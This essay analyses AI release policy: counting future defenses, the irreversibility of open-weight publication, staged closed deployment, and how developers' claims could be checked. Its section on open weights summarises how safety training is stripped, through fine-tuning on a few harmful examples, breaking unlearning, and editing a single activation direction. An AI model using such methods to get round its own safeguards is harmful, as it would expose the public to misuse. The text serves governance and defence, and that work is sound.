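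A developer could, as an exception, give credit for a future defense that needs no further invention and has a signed contract, such as respirators ordered from a factory that is already running. But it would be safer to count the respirators only as they reach the warehouse. A developer that gives no credit for other future defenses may still be able to release a model to the public by restricting its use in biology. Fable 5.1, for example, is publicly available, and its biology restrictions are meant to work whether or not anyone develops another vaccine.

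## Open-weight release: irreversibility and delay

Anthropic can restrict what Fable 5.1 does in biology, and tighten the restrictions later, because people can use the model only through services that Anthropic can control. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up that control permanently, so it cannot take the model back if a defense it was counting on is never put in place.

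### What a developer cannot take back

Copies spread quickly. An article on Z.ai's strongest open model, *GLM-5.3*, gives download figures for September 2, 2026, within days of publication, of 94,403 for GLM-5.3 and 441,348 for a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Many of these were probably repeat or automated downloads, but one surviving copy is enough to restart distribution, and the licenses let anyone modify the models and pass them on. Publishing a safer version later would not help much, because people who have downloaded the weights update them only if they want to, whereas a company that hosts its own model can switch every customer to a corrected version at once.

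Safeguards don't last either. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes how little it takes to remove them. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Some developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but the leading methods mostly hide it, and researchers have broken them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one skilled person has to do this, because they can upload the altered model for everyone else.

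The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This probably works better for biology than for hacking, because much of the danger in biology lies in specific protocols and results, while hacking seems to depend more on general programming skill. Even in biology, an attacker can give the model the missing documents.

A published model can also become more dangerous over time, as Toner warned. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came from further training of the base model it shares with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded group might have achieved a similar improvement with them. Tests before publication therefore measure only what attackers could do with current methods.

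A large model's size gives some protection, because few criminals own enough hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips) for running Kimi K3. Criminals may still be able to use a copy that somebody else hosts.

### The value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher studied this kind of decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government can preserve the land now and still build on it next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. Preserving the land therefore has extra value, because it leaves time to find out which choice is better.

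The OECD describes the extra value of waiting as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting will reveal something about it. Because of this value, waiting can be better even when acting now has a positive expected value.

The table applies the same reasoning to the earlier example, in which a released model causes 1 unit of harm a month for 24 months. A promised defense has a 50% chance of arriving, which would reduce the harm to 0.2 units a month from month 6. The table assumes that the closed model causes as much harm as the open one while it is available, and that if the defense fails, the developer takes until month 9 to accept this and withdraw the model. The last column also assumes that a rival publishes an equally capable model at month 6 whatever the developer does.

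| Choice | Harm if the defense arrives | Harm if it fails | Expected harm | Expected harm with a rival at month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the weights now | 9.6 | 24 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Release a closed model now, withdraw it at month 9 if the defense has failed | 9.6 | 9 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| Wait six months, release only if the defense has arrived | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 10.8 |

Without a rival, giving credit for future hardening is also much less risky with a closed release than with open weights. The closed release depends much less on a good forecast because the developer can respond to bad news. Its expected harm stays between 9 and 9.6 units whatever the probability of the defense arriving, while the expected harm from publishing the weights ranges from 9.6 to 24. If the developer's limit is 15 units, the closed release always passes, but the open-weight release passes only if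 the defense has at least a 62.5 percent chance of arriving.

That advantage depends on the developer withdrawing the model, which is hard to do once customers are paying for it. If the developer waits until month 18, expected harm rises from 9.3 units to 13.8.

Waiting looks best in the table partly because the table counts only harm, so never releasing anything would get the best possible score, zero. If the model also brings 0.8 units of benefit a month while it is available, and there is no rival, publishing now has an expected net value of 2.4 units. That would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth 5.4 units. Of the extra 3 units, 1.2 come from avoiding six months in which the harm exceeds the benefit, and 1.8 come from being able to cancel the release if the defense fails. If the benefit were more than 1 unit a month, the developer should publish immediately, because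 the benefit would exceed the harm even without the defense.

### When a rival publishes anyway

If a rival releases an equivalent model at month 6, waiting saves 6 units instead of 15, because attackers have that model from then on. Withdrawing a closed model at month 9 saves nothing. The developer's own release may be irreversible, but that matters little if someone else is about to make the same capability permanently available.

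Developers rarely know when a rival will publish. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, reports, citing insiders, that Z.ai had moved its planned release of GLM-5.5 from November 2026 to the end of the year. New US limits on renting advanced chips abroad could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and could delay Moonshot's Kimi K4 until mid-2027. A developer that published in October because it expected GLM-5.5 in November would have assumed that attackers would have an alternative sooner than now seems likely. If the rival in the example has only an even chance of publishing at month 6, and otherwise never publishes, waiting saves 10.5 units on average.

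Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. Commey compares how long different groups would need to get an adequate substitute. In his main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average, through theft, copying or a foreign release, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is 1 divided by its average time. After one year, about 61 percent of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of the defenders, so withholding would delay defenders more. But opportunistic attackers, who cannot get a substitute, would gain most from publication.

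Commey then compares four policies:

- permanent closed access
- early access for defenders, followed by publication
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with almost none

In the main example, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 percent and permanent closed access in 18.3 percent. Commey stresses that these shares are not probabilities. Widening the range of inputs raises the share for closed access to 32.3 percent, and narrowing it lowers the share to 7.7 percent.

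His model includes a one-time penalty for irreversibility, but the size of the penalty is an assumption. It also has the developer commit to a policy at the start, so a developer that gives defenders early access must publish on schedule even if they have achieved nothing. The model therefore leaves out the value of keeping the decision open, which Arrow and Fisher identified, and probably makes closed access look worse than it is for a developer that can still change its mind.

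### Closed deployment before publication

One way to capture that value is to offer a model as a closed service for a while and publish the weights only if things go well. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, is the most detailed version of this proposal. Defenders would get early access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted users could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

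The company says these stages should not lead automatically to publication, and that a model it holds back today may become safe to publish as defenses improve. In effect, this gives credit for hardening only after it has happened. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety.

During a closed period, the developer can see what people try to do with the model, which safeguards they get around, and how much they can improve it by fine-tuning. The developer can also check whether defenders have used their access to fix anything. Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative because it shows some of what people could do with the weights while the developer can still shut off accounts.

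A developer learns much less from a period of closed access about attackers who avoid monitored services than about those who use them. If only one in ten attackers would risk using a monitored service, a developer that sees 20 serious attempts at misuse a month should expect about 200 a month after publishing the weights. Seeing little misuse during the closed period is therefore weak evidence that publication would be safe.

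Some attacks also require the weights. Someone who has them can edit the model's internal calculations, merge it with another model, or train it for weeks without anyone noticing. Thinking Machines mentions that researchers with access to open weights found they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity. Users of an ordinary closed service could not have tried this. A developer can run attacks like this on its own model before publishing it, but it can't test methods that nobody has invented.

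Giving outside researchers the weights would help, but each copy could leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Letting researchers examine the weights on the developer's machines, without taking a copy, is safer.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or how to measure society's readiness. Without answers to these questions, a developer can easily treat the passage of time as evidence. The company also sells Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends. That is another reason to want the criteria in writing before a release begins, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

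### How developers have timed publication

GPT-2 is the best-known staged release. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, published increasingly large versions, and released the largest 264 days after the announcement. Two students had already published their own version by then. The delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but by the end it no longer kept the capability from anyone with enough skill to look for it.

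In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight language model gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and released it on August 5. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model from earlier that year. This kind of test accounts for the weakness of safeguards by measuring what the model can do after someone removes them.

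xAI has instead published older models once it has replaced them. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a month after introducing Grok 4. Such a model usually adds little to what attackers can already get, but the length of the delay depends on the company's product schedule, which has no particular connection to how quickly anyone is building defenses.

In 2026, most delays were short:

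| Model | Announced | Weights public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 264 days |
| gpt-oss | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | None after the announcement |
| Inkling | July 15, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | Late August 2026 | About two weeks |

Inkling is Thinking Machines' first model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that its full weights were available at launch and that the weights of a smaller version would follow after testing.

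Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on schedule, although testing during the closed period had revealed a problem. The UK and US government institutes tested the hosted model, and TechInformed reports that it completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) adds that the model's safeguards failed to block offensive hacking. That assessment came out four days before the release. AISI had planned to compare Kimi K3 with other open models only after the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the decision to release them.

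Moonshot had commercial reasons not to delay the open-weight release. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because it had run out of computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model on their own machines.

Z.ai's two-week delay was more deliberate. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 during that time. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that these restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organizations to register for their most capable hacking models.

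Two weeks is probably far too short for hardening. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before either publication or the attackers' first substitute:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. With his illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95, the chance is about 7 percent for an 11-day delay, 9 percent for two weeks and 60 percent for six months. The real rates may be quite different, but if defenders typically need months, a two-week delay can't help most of them, though it is long enough to test a model and perhaps fix a few urgent flaws.

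Governments have mostly left these decisions to developers. In August 2026 the White House prepared a voluntary review of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would leave out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption covered those made by US companies. This may be reasonable while these models are well behind the frontier. Once they catch up, exempting them makes little sense, because developers can't withdraw them after release as they can closed models.

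China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has let the releases continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not settled how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster considers it entirely possible that hacking threats to China's own interests will eventually lead to restrictions. A developer elsewhere therefore can't assume that Chinese labs will always publish an equivalent model soon, though the record up to late 2026 suggests they usually will.

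### The case for publishing weights

The safety argument for publishing a model usually concerns its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Thinking Machines used this argument for Inkling. Its own tests and those of four outside organizations found nothing that would add much to the danger from existing open models. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and these were no more capable in hacking or in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons than models people could already download.

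This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If attackers can already download something as good, withholding Inkling protects hardly anyone and deprives users of its benefits. Commey analyzes a similar case in which a hostile state already has a substitute. Publication is then better if its yearly benefits, including the help it gives defenders, exceed the yearly harm from new opportunistic attackers by more than a penalty for irreversibility. With his illustrative numbers, that penalty is 0.35 × 0.38, or about 0.13 units a year.

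Open-weight release has broad benefits. NVIDIA's open letter emphasizes independence, since a company that runs its own model controls its data and can't become locked into one supplier. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits across industries, including lower costs. People can also adapt open models to languages and specialized tasks that large developers neglect, and run them without a reliable internet connection.

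Open weights matter for research too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that a closed service may pass a question through several hidden steps, and possibly several models. A scientist can't be sure what produced the answer. With open weights, the scientist can calculate the probability of every possible next word and repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later. Some safety research also requires access to a model's internal activity.

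Another argument is geopolitical. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. If people are going to use open models anyway, it would be better if they used ones whose developers took safety seriously.

Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. A hospital that needs to keep its records on its own computers can often use a model well below the frontier, and vetted researchers can study a stronger one on the developer's machines. The case for open weights is therefore strong for models like Inkling but much weaker for a model that would be the best hacking tool anyone could download.

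### Whether the baseline ratchets upward

Marginal comparisons let the accepted level of risk keep rising if the baseline is always the most dangerous model already public. Williams and colleagues warned that small increases can compound, and open weights make this worse because the baseline can never fall. When a developer withdraws a harmful closed model, the next developer has to compare its own model with a safer set, but a model with published weights stays in the comparison indefinitely. It can also help produce the next model. For example, Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

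If testers can't detect a difference of less than 10 percent, each release could be 9 percent more dangerous than the last without anyone noticing, even if every developer honestly reported that its model was comparable to existing ones.

The ratchet has limits, because a developer can't honestly call a model comparable to public ones if it clearly exceeds them all. The developer could instead compare it with closed models. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai allows proprietary models in the baseline, but this can understate the added risk, because the right baseline is what attackers can actually get a model to do for them. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Fable 5 was available to the public, but its safeguards blocked most help with hacking.

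Comparing a model with releases that are only expected is even riskier. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each expecting the other to publish at month 6. Each calculates that waiting would prevent only 6 units of harm, and both may decide that this isn't worth the delay. Expected harm is 16.8 units if both publish now, but 1.8 if both wait until the defense arrives. Waiting together would therefore prevent 15 units of harm, which neither developer would see from its own calculation.

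Developers can keep the marginal test, which compares each model with what is available now, and also compare each model with a fixed reference point. They would stop when the total increase from that point became too large. The framework recommends a looser version, in which developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold. It also argues that open-weight models should face lower capability thresholds than closed ones, because more people can use and modify them without oversight.

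A limit on total harm still allows the release of more capable models as defenses improve. Developers should wait to release open weights until those defenses are in place, unless an equivalent model is already public or almost certain to appear soon.

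## How credit for future defenses could be checked

With a closed model, a developer could count some defenses before they are in place, as long as somebody checks on them and the developer narrows access if they don't arrive. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies have no rule for this, but both companies already use procedures they could adapt.

### What company policies count

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and for automated research, but not for hacking. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which lists its own protections in place by a certain date and assesses the remaining risk. Outside defenses would probably come under a catch-all heading for other considerations "material to our risk analysis",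 but Anthropic doesn't specify whether defenses that are expected but not yet in place qualify. It commits to delaying a release only in special cases, such as when it has a large lead over every competitor, and it sets no length for a defenders' head start.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group weighs four things before a release: the model's capabilities, the harm they could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other developers' models already pose. The last of these means a rival's dangerous release can affect the decision, but the list does not include the success of a patching campaign.

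Outside defenses matter indirectly, because OpenAI defines its thresholds partly by how well protected the targets are. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". If ordinary companies became much harder to attack, a model that meets this definition today might not meet it next year. Defenses would then earn credit only once they were in place, provided that OpenAI keeps its test targets up to date. Defenses also affect which dangers OpenAI tracks, since it tracks only harms that are immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy. An optimistic forecast about remedies could therefore lead OpenAI to stop tracking a danger.

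Both companies also plan to strengthen outside defenses. OpenAI promises to contribute to cyberdefense tools, and Anthropic promises to recommend ways to detect and respond to new biological threats. Neither company makes a release depend on whether this work succeeds.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes these as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments also include an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. A forecast of outside defenses would most naturally inform that decision, because the levels concern what a model can do.

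Meta's policy is one of the twelve that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the 2025 version, one of the outcomes Meta wants to prevent is AI finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. The threshold therefore depends partly on defenders' speed. Meta could measure how fast defenders patch now or predict how fast they will patch next year, and these approaches could lead to different decisions.

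### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

The best-known restricted release of 2026 happened outside these rules. Anthropic states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The main reason was the model's hacking ability, which included finding and exploiting zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic also assessed the model under the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks from it remained low.

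The two judgments are compatible because the policy uses "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a much lower threshold that includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could easily meet the legal compliance threshold and still fall far short of the policy's.

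One commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to reading the footnote as proof that the policy had failed. The commenter thought Anthropic might simply have seen a specific threat of a kind the policy wasn't meant for. That is a fair reading, and Anthropic deserves credit for holding back a model when its own policy apparently didn't require it to. But the policy also gave no guidance on when to end the restriction or whether to count the partners' progress in fixing flaws, so Anthropic could decide both as it liked.

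OpenAI's policy governed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient. The stated condition concerned the company's own safeguards, as with Fable 5. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still described the revision as a plan. Two weeks later, the company placed Astra at the Critical level.

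### Defensive uses and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries rely on them, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a safety case template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable hacking risk. The developer identifies ways attackers might use the model, turns them into test tasks, and shows that the model does badly on them. That work leaves open how thresholds should treat defensive uses.

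Setting a release threshold on the help a model gives attackers minus the help it gives defenders would hide how much the result depends on defenders. Suppose one model would cause 10 units of harm and prevent 8, while another would cause 3 and prevent 1. Both have a net harm of 2. But if defenders are slow and prevent only half as much as expected, the first model's net harm rises to 6 and the second's to only 2.5. The threshold also couldn't be tested before release, because whether a model had crossed it would depend on what defenders did afterward.

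It seems better to base the threshold on offensive ability alone and consider defensive uses in the release decision. Once a model is above the threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The developer can still argue that its safeguards work, or that defenders have fixed most of the flaws the model could find. If defenders have not yet made those fixes, the second argument depends on a forecast, and the safety case needs evidence for that forecast too.

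### What would make a promise checkable

A developer that wants credit for a future defense should name the defense, who will deliver it, by when, and how others can check that it was delivered. OpenAI already does part of this for its own safeguards by requiring a way to measure each one and a level it must reach. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. It would help if the developer put that level in writing, as a number, before the release.

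Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress. It promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them. In April 2026, it reported meeting two goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Such goals are easy to grade, but meeting them shows only that work was done. A defense should be judged by a measure closer to the harm, such as how many machines have a patch installed.

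The people who have to deliver the defense must also have agreed to do so. OpenAI advised banks to drop voice authentication, for example, but the banks had not agreed to it. A legal duty would be stronger than an agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. If such a law had real penalties, a forecaster could reasonably judge the defenses it covered more likely to be delivered.

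Someone other than the developer should verify the result. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are a good starting point. Reviewers need relevant expertise, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for income. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic has to use such a reviewer only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The rules also emphasize expertise in testing AI, but checking a defense requires people who know how hospitals or server operators install updates.

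Credit should also expire. A developer could give it only until the next Risk Report, at most six months away, and renew it only if new evidence supported the forecast. This would stop a developer from repeatedly accepting new delivery dates.

Finally, the developer needs to decide in advance what it will do if the defense is late. OpenAI's internal monitoring is a good model. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The equivalent for a release would be to return to narrower access unless the outside reviewer confirmed that the defense was in place.

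### An example: fixing the Linux kernel

Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, and OpenAI has restricted the model to approved users. Suppose that in January 2027 OpenAI wants to let many more people use these abilities and asks for credit for fixes it expects by March 1. The numbers below are invented.

The claim might be that by March 1 at least 95 percent of the 588 flaws will have a fix, and 80 percent of servers will have installed the fixes. Protection would then be 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, up from 30 percent in January. The kernel's volunteer and paid maintainers would write the fixes, Linux distributors would ship them, and cloud providers and other operators would install them. All of them would have to accept the date, and the operators are probably the least certain to do so, because updating a kernel usually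 means restarting the machine.

In March, an outside tester would rerun a random sample of the attacks on the current kernel and count a flaw as fixed only if the attack failed. Cloud providers would supply installation figures, and the tester would spot-check them. The tester should also let the model search the updated kernel again with the same budget. If it found another 500 flaws, the fixes would deserve little credit even if they all worked.

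In this example, wider access causes 1 unit of harm a month when nobody has any protection, and proportionally less as protection rises. If the target isn't met, protection stays at 30 percent. The table gives the harm over 12 months.

| OpenAI's choice | Target met | Target missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widen access in January and keep it wide | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Widen access in January, narrow it in April if the target is missed | 3.8 | 2.1 |
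| Wait for the result, widen access in April only if the target is met | 2.2 | 0 |

The fallback removes three quarters of the harm when the target is missed. Compared with waiting, credit adds 1.6 units of harm if the fixes arrive and 2.1 if they don't, but it gives people access three months earlier. That is worth it only if people would do a lot of good with the model in those months. Credit is easiest to check when a defense is nearly finished, which is also when waiting would delay access the least.

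The result could also fall in between. If the tester found that 85 percent of the flaws had fixes but only half the servers had installed them, protection would be 42.5 percent. OpenAI should then give credit for only that much. Its January forecast would have put the remaining exposure at 24 percent, less than half the true figure of 57.5 percent.

### Who should decide

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the scaling policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the advisory group's recommendation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. At both companies, people with a strong interest in releasing models would also be judging the forecasts that might permit their release.

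Anthropic has a stricter procedure for decisions to go ahead that depend heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. Its board and its oversight trust must both approve the Risk Report. Credit for other people's defenses should require at least the same approvals, since it also relies on something outside the company to justify a risky model.

An outside body would be better placed to check this credit. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties oversaw all relevant developers and judged their safety arguments. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI already test models for hacking ability and can draw on intelligence about likely attackers. But governments have their own interests. Their spies sometimes use unpatched flaws, and a government may want a domestic company to stay ahead. One sensible arrangement would be for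 a technical institute to publish the most credit the evidence supports, which the developer could not exceed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to work inside the company, not to public release. It differs from a head start for defenders because they would not necessarily get the model during that time, and nobody would have to fix anything before it ended. It could still help defenders indirectly by leaving more time between generations of models. Amodei's plan also includes outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, which would be more useful than the wait for checking credit for future defenses.

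### Too slow or too easy to game

Only a developer that wants credit for future defenses would have to wait for these checks. Others could assume no new defenses and release a model with strong safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Developers that seek credit may find the wait too long. A 30-day review is a substantial delay when a rival is only weeks behind, and a model can be out of date by the time a six-month forecast can be checked. Some checks can be quick, though. Rerunning a few hundred attacks on updated software might take days, and a tester could repeat it automatically after every update.

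Gaming is a more serious danger, because companies have a lot of freedom to interpret and change their own rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that partners had the model before the required discussion of its risks came out, and that Anthropic had left the meaning of "public deployment" unclear. Companies can also extend their deadlines. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and its new policy extended the limit to six months. Its explanation, that rushed tests are worse tests, was reasonable, but a developer could give an equally reasonable explanation for extending credit.

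Several precautions would make it harder for a developer to get undeserved credit. The outside reviewer could choose the sample and keep it secret until the test, so that nobody could fix only the flaws that would count. The developer could lose the credit if it changed the measure after release. It should also have to report defenses that have weakened, for example because an agency that helps hospitals respond to attacks has had its budget cut.

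None of this would stop a developer from seeking credit only for the defenses most likely to arrive, but this does little damage if each defense gets credit only for the attacks it blocks. Enforcement is a harder problem, since a company with millions of paying customers may refuse to narrow access when a milestone slips. Unless a regulator or a binding contract can force it to, a cautious reviewer should assume that the company might not narrow access and give less credit from the start.
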